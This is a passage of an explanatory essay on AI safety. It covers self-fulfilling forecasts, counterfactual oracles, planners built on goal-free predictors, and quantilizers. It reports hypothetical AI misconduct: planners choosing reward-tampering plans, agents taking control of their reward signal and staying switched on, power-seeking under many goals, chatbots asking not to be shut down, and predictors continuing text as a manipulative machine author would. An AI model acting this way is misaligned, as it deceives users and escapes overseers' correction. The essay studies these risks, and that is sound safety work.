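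Even if the expert has to report close to a fixed point, there may be more than one to choose from. An accurate forecast of p has an expected squared-error penalty of p(1 − p). In the bank-run example, the penalty is 0.0475 at both 5% and 95%, so the two forecasts score equally well. But if the calm fixed point were at 10%, its penalty would be 0.09, and the system would score better by forecasting a 95% chance of a run. Proper scoring rules reward confident forecasts that come true, and a panic can be easier to forecast confidently than an ordinary month.

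### Retraining and where it stops

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of repeated retraining. Its opening example is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, each model produces its own distribution of data once it is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest penalty when each model is scored on the data it produces itself. In the petrol example, the stable forecast is 60% and the optimal one is 100%.

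Retraining provably reaches a stable point under three conditions, and the distance to that point shrinks by a constant factor each round. The penalty must change smoothly, it must be curved enough that one model is clearly best for any given data, and a small change to the model must not change the data too much. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic forecast might send drivers away from whichever road it describes as busy, so that announcing a probability p of a jam makes the actual probability 1 − p. A forecaster that starts at 30% would retrain to 70%, then back to 30%, and so on forever, although a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

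If forecasts have only a weak effect, stable and optimal models end up close together. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a tenth of a point. Retraining then settles at a forecast of about 72%, while the best-scoring forecast is 75%. So the problem is serious mainly where people respond strongly to forecasts, as depositors do.

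When there are several fixed points, the forecaster's starting estimate determines which one it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a bank run with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster that starts at 55% and refits after each announcement drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% drifts up to 90%. A ten-point difference in an early estimate, perhaps from a small sample, could therefore determine whether the bank survives.

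*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves stability without the earlier conditions. The proof covers learning methods with low regret, meaning that their total penalty over time is nearly as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. A similar loop arises when developers train new generative models on web text that older models wrote. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), such retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for language models.

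Consequence-invariant training would rule out the petrol forecaster that announces 100%, but not the one that developers keep refitting. Even if every training run is consequence-invariant, the forecast can drift from 30% to 60% over successive runs.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski put these worries into a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine built to answer any question as accurately as it can. An intern objects that the answers will shape events: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise" (quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*). A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves each answer towards what would have been correct given past observations, so the answers might keep cycling and never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the machine to a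 prediction market, where someone who can cause an unlikely event has a reason to bet on it and then cause it. By the end, a cluster of connections inside the machine is planning strategically, and the learning algorithm keeps it because it also supplies useful information.

The intern's objection doesn't require the inner agent that this ending does. Many readers assumed that it still requires self-awareness, meaning that the machine would have to recognise its own answer as a cause of events. On that basis John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it wouldn't connect that machine with the calculation it was performing. Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple networks, and that using the same machinery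 to make predictions and to represent the predictor is simpler. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought training would favour models that find fixed points if their forecasts could affect the data used to score them. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if developers trained a model on data it couldn't affect and then froze it.

A forecaster can reach a fixed point without self-awareness in three ways, and removing a network's knowledge of itself would block none of them. The petrol forecaster could be a single number in a spreadsheet, and refitting would still move it to 60%. Two predictors that know nothing about themselves could also get there if each received the other's published forecasts as data. Finally, suppose a system has learned that a certain forecaster is nearly always right, and it makes its own predictions by revising a story about the future until the parts are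 consistent. A story in which that forecaster is wrong looks implausible, so the revisions tend to stop at a fixed point.

In the discussion under John_Maxwell's post, Demski described someone who keeps asking a prediction machine what they will do, and often does what it predicts. The first predictions are ordinary, but they make the person slightly more predictable. The machine then learns which patterns work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes even more regular. Demski called this "an optimization implemented by the pair of the predict-o-matic and the person." The pair is an optimiser in the broad sense, because together they narrow the range of outcomes, although neither aims at the result. The process optimises for regularity, which may be harmless (a fixed bedtime) or harmful (a gambling habit).

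### Two experiments

Documented cases are less clear-cut than the theory. The clearest recent one is a laboratory experiment by Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Participants could take two boxes or only box B. Box A held $1. Participants were told that box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before they chose, so taking both always paid $1 more. Although no AI had actually made a prediction, between 41% and 45% of participants took only box B, giving up the guaranteed dollar. When a random device filled the box instead, 15% to 26% did so.

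In a further study, 201 people made the choice five times. The supposed AI always predicted "only B" for half of them and "both" for the other half. Its predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the people predicted to take both boxes increasingly did so.

Naito and Shirado read this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could explain much of it, because people who kept finding box B empty had a good reason to start taking the sure dollar. But many real forecasts fulfil themselves in this way. For example, a credit score sets the interest rate that the borrower then has to pay. The experiment is better evidence for that kind of loop than for any special authority of AI. In a separate study that used imagined scenarios, predictions from human experts also had a somewhat larger effect than those from AI.

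In an older experiment, published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave all the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told teachers that it predicted which pupils were about to "bloom". They had picked those pupils, about 20% of the school, at random. Eight months later, the named children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others, probably because teachers treated them differently. King and Mertens (2023) use this as their main example in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, but they point to a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

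King and Mertens also note that these forecasts are hard to correct because they produce no error signal. When a policing program marks a district as a future hotspot, the department sends more patrols, and the patrols record more crime there even if the actual amount hasn't changed. The program therefore looks accurate, and someone who checks forecasts only against outcomes will never find the problem. To find it, they would have to withhold some forecasts and see what happens.

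### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

A design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, makes that withholding part of the system. They assume the worst about the oracle, treating it as a superintelligent agent that would gladly manipulate its readers to earn more reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. People ask a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
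2. The oracle writes its answer and shuts down before anyone sees it.
3. With some small probability an *erasure* happens. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero, whatever happens next, and people read the answer.

The oracle can be rewarded only for erased answers, which nobody reads, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if no one saw the forecast, so the petrol oracle would announce 30%.

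The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody saw it, so it can be wrong once people do. Once drivers hear the 30% forecast, the true chance is 45%. In a test of the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made a profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and the company makes 7.8 once that forecast is published. To stay accurate after publication, the forecast would have had to be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its forecast was erased, but not when it was published.

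The design also has practical limits. People can't ask "will this treatment work?" unless somebody tests the treatment during erasures. And if they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's forecast will describe a world in which they read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can only choose from a short list of safe answers. That may stop an elaborate deception, but it would not protect the bank, because a single "yes" could start the run. They note that this second design works worst on questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

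A mismatch between forecast and result can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the summer of 2014, one forecast projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual number was far lower. Observers later credited the forecast with helping to trigger the international response, though nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the forecast. The forecast may still have been quite a reasonable description of what would happen without action.

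A system trained only to predict has no reward to switch off, but users can still ask it what would happen if nobody read its answer. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues includes such questions, for example supposing that someone deletes the output at once. They warn that if the supposition contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and almost any answer may look valid. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that even if people ignore this system's answer, they may follow other AI systems that make much the same forecast, so the forecast can still affect the events it describes. It proposes asking about a world with no powerful AI systems. Such a world would differ greatly from the real one, and the more an imagined world differs, the less forecasts about it help people decide what to do.

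### Treating the announcement as an action

In its 2026 paper, Bengio's group instead proposes that Scientist AI should predict the effects of its own announcements but treat each one as an *intervention*, a change imposed on the world from outside. A forecast of 95% gives a depositor evidence that something is wrong with the bank's accounts, but choosing to publish 95% gives the system no such evidence and changes only what happens afterwards. The designers therefore require that supposing it publishes a given forecast can change the predictor's view of the future without changing its view of the past.

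The scaffold can then query the predictor about what would follow from each possible announcement. In the petrol example, the predictor gives 45% if 30% is announced, and 60% if 60% is announced. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to release a fixed point, which is a number the predictor would still give after taking its release into account. Each query has a single correct answer given the data and the starting beliefs, so the predictor never has to choose. If there are several fixed points, explicit code selects one by criteria that people can inspect, such as which is safest.

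This seems better than leaving the choice to a scoring rule or to wherever retraining happened to begin. But the predictor needs to know well how people respond to its announcements, and historical data contain little about that. The paper suggests creating small test cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. What the predictor learns from such simple cases may not carry over to a banking panic.

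Sometimes there is no fixed point. Suppose a town lays sandbags only if the forecast chance of a flood is at least 50%. The chance is 10% with sandbags and 80% without them, so no announced forecast can be accurate. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing a forecast that is as close as possible to being consistent. Here the closest whole-number forecast is 49%, which is 31 points too low, whereas 50% would be 40 points too high. But a forecast of 49% leaves the town without sandbags. The guardrail might well withhold that forecast, but if the town then lays no sandbags, the chance of a flood is still 80%.

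The code that makes these choices may be only a few lines long, but it has a lot of influence. In the bank example, choosing the safer fixed point means announcing 5%. Someone who had bet on the bank's collapse could reverse the rule and announce 95% using the same predictor, and the forecast would be just as accurate.

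## What happens when a planner searches through a predictor's forecasts?

The few lines of code that pick a safe announcement for the bank are already a small planner. A planner can choose among any other actions in the same way. Suppose the hospital lets a program order treatments with the help of its drug predictor. The program could run like this:

1. List the possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely the goal is if somebody takes each action.
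3. Take the action with the highest chance.
4. Observe the result and add it to the information that goes into the next question.
5. Go back to step 1.

In symbols, the program chooses the action a that maximises P(goal | do(a)). The "do" marks the action as an intervention, as with the published forecasts. If doctors have mostly given drug B to patients who were close to death, the high death rate among those patients must not count against giving the drug to this patient.

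The goal appears in the question in step 2 and in the word "highest" in step 3. Say that the predictor gives these nine answers about one patient (the numbers are invented):

| Drug | Chance of a cure | Chance that the bill stays under $5,000 | Chance that the patient returns within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 15% | 90% | 30% |

A program that maximises cures orders drug A, one that minimises bills orders C, and one that maximises repeat business orders B. All three use the same predictor, and all nine of its answers can be honest. Changing "highest" to "lowest" in the program that maximises cures would make it order the drug least likely to work.

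### The loop supplies what the predictor lacks

Scientist AI is meant to have no memory between questions. Each query starts a fresh copy, and identical queries get the same answer. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues explain that an agent usually needs a lasting internal state that stores its goals and situation and changes with new observations. A scaffold that feeds answers and results back into the next query would add such a state, and they want to avoid this when people use the system as a pure predictor.

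But the predictor can't prevent a program around it from keeping a lasting state. The hospital's program could store the goal, the drugs it has ordered and the patient's latest test results in a text file, and paste the file into every question. Programmers already build such scaffolds around language models.

Feedback also makes the combination hard to divert from its goal. If a nurse cancels an order, the next question includes the cancellation, and the program looks for the action most likely to cure the patient from there, even if nobody wrote a rule for dealing with obstacles. A hospital may want this when the obstacle is a drug shortage, but the loop treats a nurse's cancellation the same way, even when the nurse had a good reason for it.

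### AIXI, the ideal case

Marcus Hutter worked out what a planner that searches a predictor's forecasts would do with unlimited computing power. His design, AIXI, combines an exhaustive planner with the best possible predictor, Solomonoff induction. This method from the 1960s considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and favours the shorter ones.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's paper from 2000, separates passive problems from active ones. In a passive problem, such as guessing the next number in a sequence, the system's output doesn't affect its surroundings, and Solomonoff induction is enough. Playing a game is an active problem, which prediction alone doesn't solve. Hutter therefore lets the predictor take actions as inputs and adds a rule for choosing them. Slightly simplified, the value of a plan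 a with m steps is

value(a) = Σ ξ(e | a) × (r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>)

The sum runs over every possible stream e of future observations and rewards, and r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub> are the rewards in that stream. The factor ξ(e | a) is the predictor's probability for the stream if the system follows the plan. AIXI finds the plan with the highest value, takes its first action, observes the result and calculates everything again. (The full definition also lets later steps depend on what happens in between.)

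In AIXI's formula, only the rewards and the maximum express goals. The factor ξ is a predictor with no preferences, and someone could use it on its own to forecast the weather. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments, and AIXI collects the most reward over the same range. By one formal definition of intelligence, no agent can score higher than AIXI. So in theory, adding a planner to an ideal goal-free predictor produces the most capable agent possible.

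No computer can run AIXI, because nobody can compute the weights of all possible programs. Here it mainly shows that combining a planner with a predictor has no built-in limit on capability. How well the combination works with a real predictor has to be tested by experiment.

### A robot arm steered by a video predictor

Meta has built a system in which a video predictor and a search program control a robot arm that moves objects (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). Meta trained the system without any reward.

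The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and making the network predict the features of those parts rather than their individual pixels. Features are numbers that summarise what a picture shows and leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of people operating a robot arm by remote control. V-JEPA 2-AC receives the current picture, the arm's position and the arm's next movement, and predicts the features of the next picture. It was trained to reduce the distance between the predicted features and the real ones. The clips included failed attempts and had no labels showing what the operator was trying to do or whether it had worked.

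To use the arm, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place. In one set of tests, the program then chose each movement as follows:

1. It drew 800 candidate movements at random.
2. It asked the predictor what the camera would show after each one.
3. It kept the candidates whose predicted features were closest to those of the photograph, and drew 800 new candidates similar to them.
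4. After ten rounds, it carried out the result, took a new picture and started again.

Calculating each movement took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. The predictor gives one best guess instead of probabilities, so the program minimises a distance instead of maximising a probability as the formula above does.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that don't appear in the training videos. The arm reached a given position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. A model that the researchers had trained to imitate the human operators did this in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

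People gave the arm a good deal of help. For the pick-and-place task, they supplied three photographs in order (the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place), and the program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. They explain that forecasts get worse the further ahead they go, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible movements at each step, for example, there are a million six-step plans.

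Two later projects did without the extra photographs. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second predictor that forecasts longer stretches of movement. The program first searches those forecasts for a route to the final photograph, then uses the first point on the route as the goal for the ordinary, step-by-step search. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single predictor but makes it far larger, with 8 billion adjustable numbers compared with 300 million, and trains it on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot.

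| System | Photographs supplied | Success at pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Three, in order | 80% (cup), 65% (box) |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Final one only | 0% (cup), 0% (box) |
| The same with a second, longer-range predictor | Final one only | 70% (cup), 60% (box) |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion numbers | Final one only | 27% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because the objects, cameras and laboratories differed. The change from 0% to 70% is more informative. To fetch a cup, the arm must first move away from its position in the final photograph, which the step-by-step search never does. With the second predictor, the program found intermediate goals by itself. The person had specified only a picture of the cup in its new place, and the search added the step of reaching over to grasp it. This is a harmless example of an instrumental goal in a system whose networks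 learned only to predict.

Improving a predictor can also make planners that use it more effective, even if the developer only wants better forecasts. RoboJEPA, by Zholus and colleagues, compared predictors of different sizes using the same search settings. When the predictor grew from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, success at grasping a real object rose from 60% to 67%, and success at lifting one rose from 30% to 50%. In a simulated kitchen, no predictor could guide the arm to push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, after which all of them began to succeed. The larger predictors also recovered from mistakes more reliably.

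These arms are still clumsy, and anyone can switch them off. They are good evidence that a predictor without goals can drive goal-directed behaviour, but we can learn little from them about how dangerous such a combination could become.

### True forecasts and a bad plan

Meta's program scores a movement by what the camera would show. Holding a photograph of the moved cup in front of the lens would therefore score about as well as moving the cup. The arm has no photograph, so the search can't find that plan, but a more capable planner might find some other way to produce the right image without moving the cup.

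Suppose a jeweller wants a diamond to stay in its case overnight. She gives a planner the goal of having the security camera show the diamond in its case at 8 a.m. The planner considers 1,000 plans. Of these, 999 are different ways to arrange the locks, lights and patrols, and each has a 0.90 chance of meeting the goal. The remaining plan is to tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. It has a 0.99 chance, because the camera will show a diamond whatever happens to the real one.

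If the jeweller picked a plan at random, she would get the tampering plan 0.1% of the time, but the planner picks it every time. This happens even though all 1,000 forecasts are true and the predictor has no goals involving cameras or diamonds. The predictor would also have reported that the photograph leaves the diamond unprotected if it had been asked.

A planner can end up with the tampering plan without examining every plan. If it draws plans at random and keeps the best one, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup> after n draws. That is 1% after 10 draws, 10% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. Meta's program evaluates 8,000 candidates for a single movement of the arm.

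A different problem arises when the forecasts are wrong. Suppose all 1,000 plans really have a 0.90 chance, but the predictor's answers are typically off by about 0.02 in either direction. The highest answer will then be about 0.96, and the planner will choose that plan because the predictor overestimated its chance. Bengio and colleagues use the term "false treasures" for such plans, whose advantage exists only in the model. Their remedy is to have Scientist AI average over rival theories. Assran and colleagues more simply limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because their predictor's training data contained few larger movements.

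Neither remedy helps the jeweller. Better forecasts eliminate plans that score well only because of forecasting errors, but the tampering plan does have a 0.99 chance of producing the right picture. AIXI has the same weakness, since it maximises the reward signal it receives, however that signal is produced. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne that an agent's best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is to take control of its reward signal and keep itself running.

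Scientist AI should be able to estimate whether the diamond will be in its case, not only what a camera will show, so the jeweller could ask about the diamond itself and the photograph would get a low score. This is an advantage over a system that predicts only observations, but a plan can still score well while causing harm that the new question doesn't cover. For example, the plan most likely to keep the diamond in its case might involve welding the doors shut with the night cleaner inside. The jeweller can add the cleaner's safety to the goal only if she thinks of it, and the planner also searches plans she hasn't considered.

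The same problem can arise in research. Bengio and colleagues warn that using their system to design experiments that reduce uncertainty could produce plans that tamper with the source of the information. For example, a faulty instrument that always displays the same number leaves very little uncertainty about the next reading. They propose excluding such tampering from the experiments under consideration and treating the AI's own calculations as outside the imagined world. This works for the kinds of tampering the designers can describe.

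### Why many goals lead to plans that gain power

The tampering plan depends on a badly worded goal. A more general worry is that planners with very different goals may all choose plans that gain power, for example by staying switched on or acquiring money. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem about when this happens.

The paper's simplest example comes from the maze game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death has the highest score in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so a player that maximises the score stays alive in two thirds of the cases. Staying alive is the best choice more often simply because it leads to more endings.

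The theorem generalises this. Take a decision procedure that accepts some setting, such as a list of scores, and two groups of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B, with multiplicity n, if every setting that makes it favour A has n different rearrangements that make it favour B, none shared with another such setting. Each setting that favours A then has n settings of its own that favour B, so among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

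Suppose a planning program can bring about ten outcomes. One is available if it lets people switch it off tonight, and the other nine require it to keep running. Of all the possible ways to rank the ten outcomes by score, without ties, 90% put one of those nine first. In those rankings, the best-scoring plan involves not being switched off.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the same tendency holds for any rule that depends only on how well each option scores, not just for a perfect maximiser. It holds even for a rule that always picks the worst option. It doesn't hold for a procedure that makes the same choice whatever its setting, or for one too weak to reach the larger group. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it seek treasure elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive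 algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

A planner that uses a predictor is about as easy to retarget as a program can be. Changing the goal of Meta's robot arm requires a new photograph but no retraining. The theorem therefore fits this combination better than it fits a trained network, where it is unclear how changing the rewards would change the network's goals. Bengio and colleagues accept part of this point in their 2025 proposal, where they write that the risks of instrumental goals could return, even without a reward, if people ask a predictor for plans of action.

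The theorem is weaker than its title may suggest. "Most" means most rearrangements of scores among outcomes, all counted equally, including ones that give the highest score to one exact pattern of dust on the floor. People don't choose goals at random, and the theorem doesn't show how common different kinds of goals are among the ones they choose. A hospital that asks which drug will cure a patient by Friday, for example, has a goal for which owning more computers is mostly useless. The count also depends on which outcomes the planner can reach and how far ahead it looks. If the question covers only the next ten minutes, staying switched on for another year gives the planner no new options.

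Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much such theorems bear on the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. The reasonable conclusion seems to be that if somebody gives a capable planner an open-ended goal with a long time limit, plans that gain power will probably be among the best-scoring ones, and an honest predictor will forecast that they work.

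### Searching less hard

If the trouble comes from always choosing the option with the highest score, the planner could choose differently. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed a design for this called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

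A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, an ordinary way of picking actions such as copying what people usually do. It ranks the actions by their forecast results and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. In the diamond example, if every plan is equally likely in the base distribution and q is a tenth, it picks from the best 100 plans. The tampering plan is one of them, so it has a 1% chance of being picked, compared with 0.1% under a random pick and 100% under the maximiser.

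The general bound follows from the definition. Restricting the choice to the best fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. So for any kind of harm that is never less than zero,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

If q is a tenth, the quantilizer is at most ten times as harmful on average as ordinary behaviour. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or why. A planner that takes the best of ten random draws has a similar bound, because ten draws make any plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen.

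A quantilizer is also unlikely to pick rare good plans. If one plan in a million contains a new cure, a quantilizer set to the best tenth (q = 0.1) has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking it. To find the cure reliably, its users would have to set q to about one in a million, and the bound would then allow up to a million times the ordinary harm.

Instead of ranking plans, someone could ask the predictor to suppose the goal was met and say which plan was probably used. The predictor would then weigh each plan by how common it is and how often it succeeds. The chance that this produces the tampering plan depends on how hard the goal is. The table gives that chance when ordinary plans succeed 90% of the time, as before, and when they succeed only once in a million tries.

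| Way of choosing among the 1,000 plans | Ordinary plans succeed 90% of the time | Ordinary plans succeed once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Suppose success and ask which plan was used | 0.11% | 99.9% |
| At random from the best tenth | 1% | 1% |
| Take the highest score | 100% | 100% |

Supposing success is almost as safe as choosing at random when the goal is easy, but it is nearly as bad as maximising when ordinary plans almost never reach the goal, because nearly all of the successes then come from tampering. The quantilizer stays at 1% in both cases, but with the hard goal it almost always picks a plan that fails. Its users may then be tempted to lower q, which only requires changing one number in a script.

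The bound also applies to each choice separately, so a planner with a 1% chance of tampering per choice has a 63% chance of tampering at least once in 100 independent choices. Ten times the ordinary harm is acceptable only if the ordinary harm is very small. If one action in 1,000 from the base distribution would start an epidemic, the planner's chance of starting one could be as high as 1% per choice, which is too high.

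Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency towards the larger group of outcomes also holds for quantilizers that draw evenly from all outcomes, for planners that take the best of a few random draws, and for those that accept anything above a threshold. In the example with ten outcomes, even a random pick keeps the program running 90% of the time. Searching less hard therefore helps only if the candidates in the base distribution are mostly harmless. A hospital could get fairly harmless candidates by drawing its plans from what doctors have ordered in the past, but it would then almost never see a treatment that no doctor has thought of.

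## What does a predictor produce when asked for more than any human has written?

A hospital that wants a treatment no doctor has thought of can also ask a text predictor to write one down. Someone types the beginning of a document, called a *prompt*, and the predictor continues it. This is a form of *conditioning*, which means asking a predictor what follows given a certain statement or text.

A pure predictor only estimates what text would come next, even when the user means the prompt as a request. After the title "A new cure for resistant pneumonia", the most likely text is an ordinary magazine article with no cure in it. To get a cure, the user has to describe a situation in which somebody has already found one, for example by starting with the masthead of a medical journal, a date in 2040 and an editorial praising the trial results.

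*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a January 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, describes what can go wrong with such prompts. Most of it is theory about predictors far better than any that existed then, but a few illustrations use OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), it replied that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction claiming that the report contained a full solution.

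That second answer shows a limit of prompting, since in a prompt a user can only suppose that certain words exist. The hospital can ask what follows a report that claims a cure, but not what follows a real cure. Similarly, the jeweller's planner could aim only at what her camera would show. Scientist AI's source labels are partly meant to get around this limit by letting users ask about the claim itself.

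GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, even when it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and his co-authors took this as weak evidence that the model treats text from the future as fiction, so a prompt dated 2040 might produce a science fiction story. They suggest marking training documents with their real date and web address, so that a user can ask for a page from a particular source and year.

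### Who would have written it?

To continue a document well, a predictor has to work out what kind of author wrote it. Suppose the prompt describes an exceptionally strong game of chess. The players would almost certainly have been human grandmasters in 1990 but machines by 2022. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that the same shift will happen in other subjects as AI systems improve.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose machines wrote one in 1,000 texts on lung infections, and the hospital's prompt describes a text so good that only one human text in a million and one machine text in 100 would match it. Out of a billion texts, machines wrote a million, and 10,000 of those match. People wrote the other 999 million, and about 999 of those match. So the chance that a machine wrote a matching text is 10,000 out of 10,999, or about 91%.

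| Quality the prompt calls for | Human texts this good | Machine texts this good | Chance that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| Outstanding | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 33% |
| Almost unheard of | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| Beyond any known human work | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The share of machine-written texts is the same in every row, so the chance rises only because the user asks for something better. If that share grew to one text in ten, the chance would rise to 53% even in the first row.

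Once the predictor expects a machine author, the accurate continuation is whatever that machine would write. If the machine is trustworthy, the hospital may get its cure. If it has aims of its own, the accurate continuation includes any manipulation it would add, such as a drug that works but leaves patients dependent on it for life. If one in ten of the machines capable of writing such a text would use it to manipulate readers, the hospital has about a 9% chance of receiving a manipulative answer, even though the predictor is not trying to deceive anyone.

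This doesn't require a malign AI to exist or to have written any of the training data. The predictor only has to assign a high probability to such an author as the source of the prompt, and it doesn't have to be superintelligent to do so. Hubinger and his co-authors compare it to a human researcher doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow. They are right, but a mediocre predictor would get the manipulation wrong as well as the cure, so the danger grows with the predictor's skill.

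Prompts for superhuman work are also fairly safe if the predictor forecasts that advanced AI systems will be trustworthy, but dangerous if it forecasts that they will be dangerous. A researcher who hoped to use the predictor to make AI safe would therefore get the worst help in the situation where AI safety research was most needed.

### Characters with goals

A system that only predicts still has to anticipate what people with goals will do. To continue a crime novel, it must work out what the poisoner would do next and, a few pages later, how the detective would catch her. It gains nothing if either of them succeeds. According to the more general *prediction orthogonality thesis*, a predictor can depict agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts the thesis as basically right.

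Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, describes how this could make a safety plan fail. If a system that only imitates people must also imitate how they plan, "the implied dangers end up pretty much the same."

Depicting a character differs from having its aims, so "pretty much the same" goes a bit too far. The poisoner exists only while the text is about her. The user can end the scene or ask for the detective instead, and the predictor will continue just as well. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) applies this distinction to chatbots that ask people not to switch them off. On this view, the chatbot is playing one of the many human speakers in its training text and has no agenda of its own. If so, a different prompt may be enough to remove the behaviour, whereas an agent that really wanted to survive could work around the new prompt.

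The distinction matters much less once someone acts on the text. An ordinary player who takes on a predictor that accurately continues a world champion's games loses, even though the predictor doesn't want to win. Cohen and Hutter were right that a simulated plan is only a prediction about somebody's emails, but if a scaffold sends every email that a depicted fraudster writes, the victims lose real money.

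### Asking for human work

The obvious remedy is to describe a world where a human must have written the text. The prompt could mention a long slump in AI research or a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories. *Conditioning Predictive Models* even considers a nuclear war that leaves enough researchers alive to keep working for decades.

A sufficiently powerful AI could fake the evidence for any of this. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a malign AI already existing and producing exactly the documents in the prompt. If the disaster and the cure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of really happening, the probability that the documents were faked would be only 9%. If they had a one in a million chance, it would be 99%. Each extra detail that excludes machines also makes the real events less likely, so beyond some point adding details makes fakery more probable.

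This argument depends heavily on the hidden AI choosing to fake these particular documents, though it could fake countless others. If only one such AI in 1,000 would choose these, the 99% falls to 9%. Hubinger and his co-authors note that the limit moves in this way, but nobody knows what probability a real predictor would assign.

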